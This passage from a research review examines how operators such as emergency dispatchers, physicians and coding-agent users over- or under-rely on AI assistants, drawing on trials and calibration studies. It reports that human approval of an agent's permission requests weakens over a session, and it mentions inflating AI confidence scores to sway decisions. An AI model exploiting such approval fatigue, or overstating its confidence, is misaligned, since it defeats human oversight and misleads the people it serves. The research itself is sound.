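People may have learned something even if their estimates didn't change. For the person at 70 per cent with S equal to 10, one right answer should raise the belief to 8/11, or about 73 per cent, but someone who rounds to the nearest ten would leave the slider at 70. People may also have left their estimates unchanged because they were tired of answering the same question 30 times. Biswas and colleagues therefore claim only that the reported estimates did not change, and note that ten trials per task are too few to identify the reasons.

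Their analysis is useful for a control room because it separates failures that need different remedies. An operator may see an error and not change their beliefs about the tool, in which case a monthly summary of its record might work better than another single example. If the operator's beliefs change too little, more evidence may be enough. An operator may also come to doubt the tool but rely on it as much as ever, like the signaller who left ARS running because he was too busy to do without it. A second person on the desk might help him, but another briefing on the tool's faults would not. In the experiment, participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy did predict whether they used it, but they had only one task to do at a time.

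### How reliance changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines records of how programmers use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, over hundreds of sessions. By default, the agent asks for approval before each action, but users can let it act without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it take every action without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among those with 750 sessions.

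Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and next stopping. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from checking each step in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users resemble the signallers, who let ARS set most routes and intervene briefly.

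Part of the rise may reflect a change in how users stop the agent. A user who approves every step can refuse a bad action and rarely needs to interrupt. Once the agent runs without asking, interrupting is the only way to stop it. Interruptions could therefore increase even if users were catching fewer errors. Anthropic asked its own model to classify a sample of interruptions, and the most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. The data do not measure how many errors users should have stopped but didn't.

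The comparison has other weaknesses as evidence of learning. People who got poor results from the agent may have given up before reaching 750 sessions, leaving the more satisfied users in the experienced group. Some of the shift may only reflect users eventually changing a default setting. Anthropic also released new models and improved the product during the period, so users were not learning about one fixed assistant. Programmers can usually test code before it does harm, whereas a dispatcher has no comparable way to test a priority.

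A later test suggests that experience can also make checking worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. The company had a vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the figures to argue for replacing manual approval with its own automated check. The testers also had less reason to care, because they were not working on their own projects, but that was true from the start of a session, so it does not easily explain why they refused fewer commands later.

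These findings can both be true. Over months, a user may learn which jobs the agent handles badly and watch those more closely. The same user, after seeing dozens of harmless requests in an afternoon, learns to expect requests to be harmless. That expectation is correct for nearly all requests, but it doesn't help with a dangerous command unlike anything the user has seen the agent propose.

### Less regular errors in language models

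Operators' ability to learn where a fixed tool fails depends on its errors recurring in recognisable conditions, and language models' errors often do not. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a model can answer one prompt correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. Small changes in wording, length or formatting can cause the error, and users cannot tell in advance where the model will fail. The paper cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar.

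This resembles the version of Bansal and colleagues' game that players failed to learn, in which errors occurred both in cases that fit any rule they could state and in cases that did not. The randomness in the assistant's word choice makes its failures even harder to learn. Suppose an assistant misjudges 10 per cent of calls on noisy lines and 2 per cent of calls on clear ones. A dispatcher who kept a careful tally would need about 140 calls of each kind to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the assistant failed on every noisy call and no others, a handful of each kind would be enough.

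Pooled test results can reveal some patterns in a model's errors. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill required. They looked for skills on which a model got at least a third of the problems wrong, excluding one skill with zero accuracy as an outlier. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6 per cent of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2 per cent of its errors.

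Both models are now well out of date, but the comparison suggests that warnings about weak skills can miss most errors, and this problem may grow as models improve. On every other skill in the comparison, GPT-4o was right more than two-thirds of the time. A single warning would be easy for users to remember, but it would cover only about one error in nine. Lowering the cut-off would cover more errors but would also warn people away from many right answers. Stringham and colleagues accept that a lower cut-off may be justified where mistakes are dangerous. They also found that automatic methods for discovering such patterns had mixed success, so somebody may have to choose the right categories before any pattern appears.

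Teaching people the patterns had a limited effect. Mozannar and colleagues had earlier found that such lessons made people more accurate when they worked with an image-recognition model, but not when they answered exam questions with a language model. In their user study, Stringham and colleagues found that teaching helped people predict when the model would fail, but did not improve the accuracy of person and model together. Their explanation is that someone may rightly decide not to use the model and still be unable to solve the problem.

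A trained dispatcher should be better placed to act on a warning that the assistant is weak on certain calls, since setting priorities is already part of the job. How much the warning helps then depends on how well the dispatcher can judge those calls unaided. If the dispatcher also finds them hard, as may well happen with a noisy line, the warning is a reason to slow down, ask the caller again or get a colleague to listen, but it won't show which priority is right.

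## Whether operators rely on assistants too much or too little

An operator who has learned roughly where an assistant fails may still follow it too often or too rarely. The two errors need opposite remedies, so it matters which is more common. Experiments have found both among trained professionals, and in a prominent case from emergency dispatch, operators appear to have ignored an assistant's advice.

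### The Copenhagen trial

A dispatcher who recognises a cardiac arrest during an emergency call can tell the caller how to give chest compressions. The chance of survival falls by about 10 per cent for each minute without resuscitation, according to *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021), which assesses an AI system built to help dispatchers. Recognising a cardiac arrest by telephone is hard because the caller is never the patient and may mistake a dying person's gasps for normal breathing.

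In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested a machine-learning system for recognizing cardiac arrest on emergency calls to 112 in Copenhagen. The system transcribed each call and estimated every second how likely an arrest was. If the estimate passed a preset threshold, a conspicuous alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. The researchers had already tested the same model on 108,607 recorded calls from 2014, and it was a fixed assistant because nobody retrained it between the two studies. Its accuracy on live calls was almost the same as on the recordings.

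From September 2018 to December 2019, whenever the model suspected a cardiac arrest, a computer randomly decided whether to show the dispatcher an alert. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they heeded it, they were supposed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician immediately. The main comparison covered 654 cardiac arrests that the national register later confirmed. It excluded false alarms and calls in which someone had already started resuscitation.

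| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Calls with resuscitation instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant (P = .15 for recognition). The model was faster than the dispatchers, who recognised an arrest on average 20 seconds after the alert appeared. When the alert was hidden, they took 22 seconds from the moment it would have appeared, so seeing it hardly changed their speed.

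But the trial had little room to show a benefit. Blomberg and colleagues chose the sample size to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts recognised 90.5 per cent of the arrests, so the largest possible improvement was 9.5 points. This rate was high because the comparison included only arrests that the model had flagged, and dispatchers tended to recognise these too. Across all the arrests in calls that the model processed, dispatchers recognised 77.5 per cent and the model 85.0 per cent. Calculated from the counts in the table, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of showing alerts runs from about 1.6 points worse to 6.8 points better, which rules out a large improvement but not a modest one.

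### How often the alerts were right

The model processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 (0.66 per cent) concerned a confirmed arrest. Its sensitivity, the share of arrests it flagged, was 85.0 per cent. Its specificity, the share of other calls it correctly left alone, was 97.4 per cent, so it wrongly flagged the remaining 2.6 per cent. Both figures sound good, but there were about 150 times as many other calls as arrests:

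- arrests flagged: 0.850 × 1,110 ≈ 944
- other calls flagged: 0.026 × 167,939 ≈ 4,366
- share of alerts that were right: 944/(944 + 4,366) ≈ 17.8 per cent

This last figure is the positive predictive value. A cardiac arrest was about 27 times as likely in a call that triggered an alert as in an average call, yet more than four in five alerts were false. When dispatchers themselves suspected a cardiac arrest, they were right 55.8 per cent of the time.

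Copenhagen had about 65 dispatchers, so each saw an average of 40 alerts during the trial. About 7 of those were right, but dispatchers had little chance to find out which. Zicari and colleagues report that ambulance crews had no structured way to tell dispatchers what they had found. A dispatcher who ignored an alert might never learn whether the patient had been in cardiac arrest.

### Two readings of the same result

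Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and regret not giving them more training. If dispatchers had heeded every alert, including those that the trial hid, they would have recognised another 54 cardiac arrests: 22 that they missed with the alert on screen and 32 that they missed without it. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7 per cent, from 56,449 to 57,968. The increase would have been larger, but by the researchers' count nearly two thirds of the false alerts were for calls that already received the full response.

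The other reading is that dispatchers responded sensibly to alerts that were mostly wrong. The alerts they rejected were correct less often than the 17.8 per cent figure for all alerts, because most of the true alerts concerned arrests that dispatchers recognised anyway. The trial's two groups had 4,283 false alerts in total. The dispatchers' own sensitivity and positive predictive value imply that they wrongly suspected an arrest in about 680 of all the calls the model processed. Even if every one of those calls also had a false alert, that leaves about 3,600 false alerts where the dispatcher correctly saw no arrest. So when the model flagged an arrest and the dispatcher did not suspect one, the model was right in about 54 cases out of 3,650, or one in 68. If none of the dispatchers' false alarms coincided with the model's, it was right in only one in 80. These figures are approximate, because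 the 54 do not include arrests in the calls that the researchers excluded.

Dispatchers also had information that the model lacked. Passing buses and scraping chairs had set off false alarms in an earlier version, so the developers made the model ignore background noise, although some sounds are good signs of a cardiac arrest. The model had been trained only on Danish calls, while some dispatchers understood other languages. It also missed more arrests when the caller was not with the patient.

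Guo and colleagues propose a measure that separates following advice too rarely from following it in the wrong cases. The dispatchers did well at avoiding the second error. They recognised 92 per cent of the 654 flagged arrests and rejected at least 84 per cent of the false alerts, whether those alerts were shown or hidden. Results were similar without the alert, so the dispatchers did this mainly by listening to the caller.

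It is still unclear whether dispatchers should have followed more alerts. Full compliance would have meant 1,519 extra emergency responses and 54 more arrests recognised, or about 28 responses per arrest. It would have been worthwhile if recognising one more arrest during the call outweighed the burden of those 28 responses, including any delay to other patients. That decision belongs to the service that sets the model's threshold, because a dispatcher cannot make it during a call. Recognising 54 more arrests also does not mean saving 54 lives, since fewer than one patient in ten survives an arrest outside hospital. The trial did not measure survival, which its organisers thought would take about eight years in one city.

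An alert that is too weak to justify sending an ambulance can still be useful. According to Zicari and colleagues, when an alert appeared, dispatchers had instructions to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. A nearly one-in-five chance of cardiac arrest easily justifies the seconds this takes. On this account, a dispatcher who repeated the questions and then concluded that the patient was not in cardiac arrest was complying with the alert, although the trial would count the case as a failure if that conclusion was wrong.

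### The Z-Inspection assessment

Zicari and colleagues used Z-Inspection, a procedure for assessing AI systems against the European Union's ethics guidelines. Their team included specialists in medicine, law, ethics and computing. They did not involve the company that built the model, and they reproduced the trial's findings from anonymised data. Their assessment was still less independent than an outside audit. They describe the experts as independent, but they also call the exercise a self-assessment carried out jointly with the system's owner, and Blomberg and Christensen co-wrote the paper.

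The team suggests several reasons why the alerts changed so little. Dispatchers may not have trusted the model or paid enough attention to its alerts. They may have seen it as a way to expose their mistakes rather than a chance to learn. Repeated false alarms may have led to alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to warnings. Before the trial, dispatchers had a one-hour session at a staff meeting and a pilot month in which most of them could see an alert. They also had no way to see what had triggered an alert.

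The paper presents these as hypotheses to check. Zicari goes further in slides also titled *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, saying that the trial showed "an important lack of trust" that affected its outcome. But the trial recorded what dispatchers did, not how much they trusted the model. Dispatchers whose trust matched the model's track record could have produced much the same results.

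The team also raises the possibility of making alerts compulsory. It argues that letting dispatchers ignore the model can be expected to lead to deaths, because the model finds more cardiac arrests than dispatchers do. This follows only if the extra responses do not cause more deaths among other patients than they prevent, and the team warns that false alarms take ambulances away from those patients. Copenhagen put the system into regular use in autumn 2020, before the trial's results were published, and left dispatchers free to ignore it.

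### When the assistant stays silent

The Copenhagen trial could not detect one kind of over-reliance, in which an operator takes the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, call this "AI omission trust". They expect it to grow as a tool earns trust, because the more an operator believes that a detector catches everything, the more a lack of alerts will reassure them. It may also go unnoticed afterwards, since the record would show that a person missed a problem but would contain nothing from the AI. Their paper is conceptual and has no data on how often this happens.

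Dispatchers in Copenhagen would find it hard to unlearn the habit of relaxing when the model raised no alert, because they would nearly always be right. Only about one in 1,000 calls without an alert was an arrest, yet those calls included about 166 of the 1,110 arrests, or 15 per cent. The main comparison covered only calls that the model had flagged, so it could not show whether dispatchers became less alert on the others. During the trial, the lack of an alert might also have meant that the computer had hidden one or that the system was down, as it was for about a quarter of calls. In regular use, with every alert visible, the lack of one would seem more reassuring.

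### A Swedish trial in which dispatchers followed the tool

Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, tested a different kind of advice, about which patient should go first when more are waiting than there are ambulances. At two Swedish dispatch centres, staff selected the low-priority patients competing for the next ambulance and pressed a button to compare them. In a random half of these comparisons, a model marked the patient it rated at highest risk. The dispatcher then conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls and made the final choice. The researchers froze the model at the start and updated it twice with newer data over almost four years.

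Spangler and colleagues judged each choice by the vital signs that the ambulance crew later measured. Across 1,245 comparisons, the first ambulance went to the patient in the worst condition, or to one of those tied for worst, 68.3 per cent of the time with the tool and 62.5 per cent without it. Picking at random would have achieved 55.7 per cent. The difference between using the tool and not using it only just reached statistical significance (P = 0.047), and the researchers warn that filling in the missing data again could put the result on either side of the threshold.

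With the tool, dispatchers chose the patient it had marked 80.9 per cent of the time. Without it, they chose the patient it would have marked 54.0 per cent of the time, so the advice clearly influenced them. Always following the tool would have made them right 72.2 per cent of the time and raised their accuracy by 9.7 percentage points, but they gained only 5.8. The remaining 3.9 points come from the 19.1 per cent of cases in which they chose someone else. In those cases, the tool's choice was right about 20 percentage points more often than theirs (3.9/0.191). On average, they still relied on it too little.

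Staff may have tried to get more of the assistant's advice than the trial allowed. The researchers excluded 350 comparisons because staff had repeated them before sending an ambulance, and 200 of these had originally been in the group without advice. Chance alone should have produced a more even split. The advice also seems to have sped up decisions, since the median time from comparison to dispatch was 96 seconds with it and 202 seconds without it.

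Several differences from Copenhagen probably made this tool easier to follow. Swedish dispatchers asked for its advice when they had a decision to make, whereas the Copenhagen alerts interrupted a conversation. They had to send the ambulance to somebody, so following the tool did not use an extra vehicle. Without the tool, their choices were only 6.8 points better than chance, which gave them less reason to prefer their own judgement.

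It is less clear whether their reliance would last. Spangler and colleagues found no significant change in compliance over time, but their best estimate was that the odds of following the tool fell by about 2 per cent a month (P = 0.07). This decline may be due to chance, but if it is real, the odds would have fallen by more than half over the whole trial.

Randomised evidence of this kind is scarce. A scoping review, *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (2026), found only one randomised trial among the five studies it classed as dispatch support.

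### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Trials of real tools rarely contain enough wrong advice of the right kind to show how people handle it, so some researchers insert errors deliberately. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model, alongside ordinary reference materials. Half had access to unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

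Physicians offered AI advice that contained errors scored an average of 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for the other group. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases would have fallen by about 28 points, twice the average drop. Using the advice was optional, and about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

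This is strong evidence that wrong advice can affect even people trained to expect it, but part of the loss came from lacking good advice rather than from over-reliance. The trial had no group working without AI. A physician who rejected all three errors would still have had to solve those cases alone, while physicians in the other group had correct advice. The physicians could probably have avoided some of the loss, though. In a follow-up trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), those who also saw ratings of the advice's likely accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the advice.

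A mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, compared readers with different amounts of experience. Twenty-seven radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The share of mammograms that the readers classified correctly fell sharply when the suggestion was wrong:

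| Readers | Usual share correct | Share correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of these cases wrong. The ten right answers at the start may have contributed, because they gave readers a reason to trust the system, and readers had no warning that it was about to get worse. The researchers simulated the product, so the figures show how readers can respond to advice presented as coming from AI, not how often a real tool would mislead them.

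The Copenhagen alerts were wrong far more often than the suggestions in either experiment, yet dispatchers rejected most of the false ones. A high error rate does not by itself produce over-reliance if people can judge the case independently. The dispatchers could question the caller, while radiologists had only the image and physicians who doubted a recommendation could get no new facts from the written cases.

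### What reviews can say about the balance

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did not outperform whichever of the two was better alone. Readers sometimes take this as evidence of over-reliance, but it could equally result from people rejecting good advice. Two identities help to separate the errors. The first compares the combination's accuracy with the assistant's:

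combination − assistant alone = good overrides − bad overrides

A good override replaces a wrong answer from the assistant with a right one, and a bad override does the reverse. The second makes the comparison with the operator:

combination − operator alone = errors the advice corrects − errors the advice causes

If an assistant is right 90 per cent of the time, an operator alone 70 per cent and the two together 85 per cent, the advice has corrected more errors than it caused, but the operator has rejected correct advice more often than they have corrected wrong advice. The operator would do better by following the assistant more often. If the operator is more accurate than the assistant but does worse with it than alone, the main problem is over-reliance. An average across both kinds of experiment cannot show whether over-reliance or under-reliance is more common.

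The review *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports another finding by Vaccaro and colleagues: a person and an AI working together are more likely to outperform either one alone when the person is better at the task than the AI. One likely reason is that someone who is good at a task can tell which advice to reject. The review also notes that over-reliance is often a rational choice about how much effort to spend on checking. Suppose an assistant is wrong in 1 case out of 100, a check would catch half of its errors, and each uncaught error adds 200 minutes of work. A check then saves an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × 200 = 1 minute, so it is worthwhile only if it takes less than a minute. A much longer check is worthwhile where an error could kill someone, but an operator under pressure to answer the next call may still skip it.

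*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), a reanalysis of Vaccaro and colleagues' studies, argues that their average is too pessimistic. Most of the experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as feedback on whether each decision was right. Experiments with this feedback had somewhat better results, but they also differed in other ways, so the evidence is tentative. If this explanation is correct, many laboratory participants were like the Copenhagen dispatchers, who had to decide how far to trust a tool without finding out when it was right.

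Physicians appeared to under-rely on a language model in one trial of diagnosis. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports that 50 physicians worked either with conventional resources alone or with a language model as well. Access to the model did not significantly improve their reasoning, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians using conventional resources. The physicians may have rejected right answers, but they may also have asked the model narrower questions and never seen its full diagnosis. In the second case, they would need practice in using the model, and greater trust would help little. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reports that a later randomised trial of GPT-4 on patient-care tasks found a modest improvement.

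*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested for over-reliance using 122 low-confidence questions, of which the model got 46 right and 76 wrong. Seeing the model's top answers made people much more accurate on the questions it got right but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy on those it got wrong. On the latter, people adopted a wrong answer from the model more than half the time. The researchers take the difference in improvement as a sign of over-reliance. Some of this reliance may be harmless, since people who would have been wrong anyway are no less accurate for adopting a different wrong answer.

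*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) measured both over-reliance and under-reliance in the same people. Twenty-three experienced quiz players competed in teams with AI agents over 24 matches. In one part of the game, the human players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two agents, and then gave a final answer. They missed 3.9 per cent of opportunities to benefit from a correct suggestion, and wrong suggestions misled them 1.7 per cent of the time. Under-reliance was more common, but both rates were low, and the teams did better than either people or AI alone.

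Players under-relied much more when one agent agreed with their wrong answer, failing to adopt the right answer 64.5 per cent of the time. A control room with two assistants could have the same problem, since an operator may treat agreement from one as a reason to dismiss the other.

The balance changed when players had to decide in advance whether an agent could answer without them. Teams could "mute" an agent for the rest of a 20-question game, much as a signaller can switch off ARS. They muted it too late in 73 per cent of cases, often after it had already lost them points, and too early in 18 per cent, by an average of 9.8 questions. Over-reliance was therefore more common, but under-reliance lasted longer. Quiz players risk only points, and the agents' accuracy ranged from 30 to 80 per cent, so neither set of rates would apply directly to a control room.

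### How the balance shifts as assistants improve

A more accurate assistant gives operators fewer chances to follow wrong advice and more chances to reject correct advice. Suppose an operator working alone is right in 70 cases out of 100, and the assistant's errors are independent of the operator's. The table shows the number of cases in which only one of them is right.

| Assistant's accuracy | Only the assistant is right | Only the operator is right |
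|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18 | 28 |
| 80% | 24 | 14 |
| 95% | 28.5 | 3.5 |

An operator who defers to the assistant in half of these cases, whatever its quality, would miss 9 right answers and accept 14 wrong ones with the weakest assistant. With the strongest, the same operator would miss about 14 right answers and accept fewer than 2 wrong ones. The operator's main error would therefore be over-reliance with the weakest assistant and under-reliance with the strongest.

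For some diagnostic tasks, assistants may already be well past that point. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports that its system was right on 83 per cent of very hard simulated cases, and generalist physicians with reference materials on 36 per cent. If both rates applied to the same cases, the system would be the correct one in at least 79 per cent of those where only one of the two was right, however their errors overlapped.

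Physicians in that position would need a specific reason to override the system, such as a fact missing from its input. They would also find it harder to catch its remaining errors, because few people can recognise a wrong answer to a problem they could not have solved, and complacency may add to the difficulty. So over-reliance can become less frequent and still cause the worst accidents.

### Which conditions produce which error

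Relative ability is only part of the explanation, since the Copenhagen model also found more arrests than dispatchers did. People may also lean towards whichever choice requires less of them. Acting on an alert in Copenhagen meant sending an ambulance and a physician on a suspicion that was usually wrong, while ignoring it required no action. In the written diagnosis trial, accepting the recommendation saved physicians from having to find another diagnosis before time ran out.

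Whether operators form their own opinion before seeing the assistant's answer probably also matters. The quiz players had committed to an answer before they saw the agents' suggestions, and their more common error was keeping it. An operator who sees a complete, plausible answer first has no opinion of their own to compare it with. Asking operators to decide first should therefore reduce over-reliance, but may increase under-reliance among people who are confident and wrong.

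Operators' experience with a tool shifts their reliance on it in the same direction as its visible record. They learn to dismiss a tool that often gives false alarms, as Parasuraman and Riley found with earlier automation, and to accept one after a run of right answers like the one that opened the mammogram study. Either habit can persist after the conditions that justified it have changed, and it won't correct itself if operators don't learn the outcomes.

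The same operator can rely on an assistant too little for one task and too much for another. A dispatcher might dismiss a cardiac arrest alert because the last five were false, then accept the same assistant's summary of the call without noticing that it gives the wrong floor. A survey of how much the dispatcher trusts "the AI" would average the two and might show no problem. To find either error, the employer would have to record separately how often staff reject correct alerts and how often they accept wrong summaries.

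## Whether confidence scores, explanations and warnings improve reliance

Once an employer knows whether its operators mostly reject right advice or accept wrong advice, it can ask the developer to add, for example, a confidence score, an explanation or a warning. Any of these can make operators follow right and wrong advice alike more often, or less often. Helping operators pick out the wrong advice is much harder, and several promising remedies have not worked.

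### What a confidence score should mean

A confidence score estimates the probability that the assistant's answer is right. Scores are calibrated if, for example, answers with a score of 80 per cent are right 80 per cent of the time. An operator could use a calibrated score as p in the earlier rule and accept the advice when p is greater than c/(b + c).

To measure how far scores are from this ideal, researchers sort answers into groups with similar scores. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

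ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group/all answers) × |accuracy − average score|

Suppose a dispatch assistant gives 50 suggestions a score of 90 per cent, and 40 of them are right. It gives another 50 a score of 60 per cent, and 35 of those are right. The average score and the overall accuracy are both 75 per cent, but the first group's scores are 10 points too high and the second group's are 10 points too low, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 10 points. If advice is worth accepting only when it is right more than 85 per cent of the time, a dispatcher who believed the scores would accept the first group, which is right only 80 per cent of the time, and do harm on balance.

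Confidence scores can be calibrated without helping operators decide which answers to check. An assistant that is right 75 per cent of the time and always displays 75 per cent has an expected calibration error of zero, but it gives right and wrong answers the same score.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 language models released in 2024 and 2025 for answers and confidence scores. The average confidence score was 88 per cent, but only 79 per cent of the answers were right. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy tests. One test asked for a person's age at death, given only their sex and an age they had already reached. On the hardest version, the average confidence score was 34.2 per cent, while the true probability of being right was 9.6 per cent.

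Models that reason through a problem before answering had an average calibration error (ECE) of 3.7 points on this test, compared with 15.0 for the others, so newer assistants may give more accurate confidence scores. But if the pattern persists, scores will be most inflated on unusual and difficult calls, where a dispatcher most needs them.

Confidence scores are harder to interpret for agents that carry out many steps. If each of ten steps has a 95 per cent chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 60 per cent. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that measures taken from work on classifying single items, such as expected calibration error (ECE), miss much of what matters in agents, which repeatedly have to decide whether to act, gather more evidence, check a result or ask for help.

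### How people use accurate and inaccurate scores

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when an AI's confidence scores don't match its accuracy. Participants judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time in every condition, but its average score was 60, 70 or 80 per cent, depending on the condition.

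In the first experiment, 126 people did ten practice tasks without feedback. In the second, another 126 people read beforehand whether the scores were too low, accurate or too high, and received feedback on each practice task. Nobody received feedback on the 30 tasks that followed. In the table, misuse means following wrong advice and disuse means rejecting correct advice.

| Average score | Notice and feedback | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy |
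|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (accurate) | No | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
| 70% (accurate) | Yes | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | No | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |
| 80% (too high) | Yes | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 points |
| 60% (too low) | No | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| 60% (too low) | Yes | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 points |

Only about a quarter of the people shown inaccurate confidence scores noticed the problem without help, but about three quarters did with help. With help, people shown inflated scores followed wrong advice less often but rejected right advice more often, and their accuracy did not improve significantly. People shown scores that were too low did not change significantly on any of these measures.

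People came to trust the AI's answers less, although it was as accurate as before. It would have been more sensible to subtract ten points from its inflated confidence scores. The notice may have contributed to the loss of trust, because its example of an overconfident AI had 90 per cent confidence and 70 per cent accuracy, a gap twice as large as the real one. Li and colleagues also ran the experiments one after the other, so differences between the two sets of participants could explain some of the change.

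People can learn to correct for confidence scores that are too high or too low if they get enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge whether an AI was right from its confidence score alone, and showed them the result after each of 50 trials. By the last ten trials, people judged correctly 87 per cent of the time with inflated scores, 88 per cent with scores that were too low, and 86 per cent with standard scores. A fourth group had reversed scores, with high scores on the wrong answers. This group averaged only 69 per cent, and 44 per cent of its members never learned to use the scores well.

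Li and Steyvers describe the correction with a formula, in which c is the displayed score and v is the accuracy that a person infers from it:

log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × log(c/(1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to the score. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 believes the scores exactly as displayed. If experience with an overconfident assistant lowers b to −1, they will treat a displayed 90 per cent as 77 per cent and a displayed 60 per cent as 36 per cent. After each result, the difference between what happened and what the person expected changes both b and w.

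Such learning suits a fixed assistant, because its scores may stay inflated in the same way until the next version. But participants saw every result immediately, and the scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect observer could have judged 97 per cent correctly. The Copenhagen dispatchers could not have learned in this way, because they seldom found out whether an alert had been right.

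Every group in Li and colleagues' experiments saw scores, so the experiments don't show whether accurate scores are better than none. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, provide some evidence that scores help. They had 108 people answer 20 questions about meals for someone with diabetes, first alone, then with an AI's suggestion, and then with one of six additions to the interface. Confidence scores significantly improved accuracy (P = 0.004). People who saw the scores also saw an estimate of their own performance, so comparing the two may have helped as much as the AI's score. The trial that showed physicians the likely accuracy of diagnostic advice, described earlier, also found a benefit.

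Chen and colleagues' findings on the other designs are less clear. They write in the abstract that text explanations and charts of past performance improved decisions, but in the results section they report a significant gain for visual explanations and only a borderline one for the charts. With 18 people per design, the study is too small to rank the designs conclusively.

Bad advice was about as likely to mislead people as good advice was to correct them, so their reliance on the AI had much room for improvement. When people had the right answer and the AI then gave a wrong one, they switched to a wrong answer in 94 of 203 cases (46 per cent). When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer in 200 of 481 cases (42 per cent).

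Even an accurate confidence score helps only if the operator has a better option when the score is low. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but made no better decisions. They struggled with the same cases as the AI. A dispatcher in that position could still respond to a low score by asking the caller again.

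*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews earlier research suggesting that deliberately overstating confidence can sometimes improve results, perhaps when people would otherwise reject too much good advice. It would be a poor remedy in safety operations, because operators would rely on a figure the developer knows to be false. Li and colleagues also warn that developers could use the same technique to manipulate people into decisions that harm them.

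### Why explanations can persuade without informing

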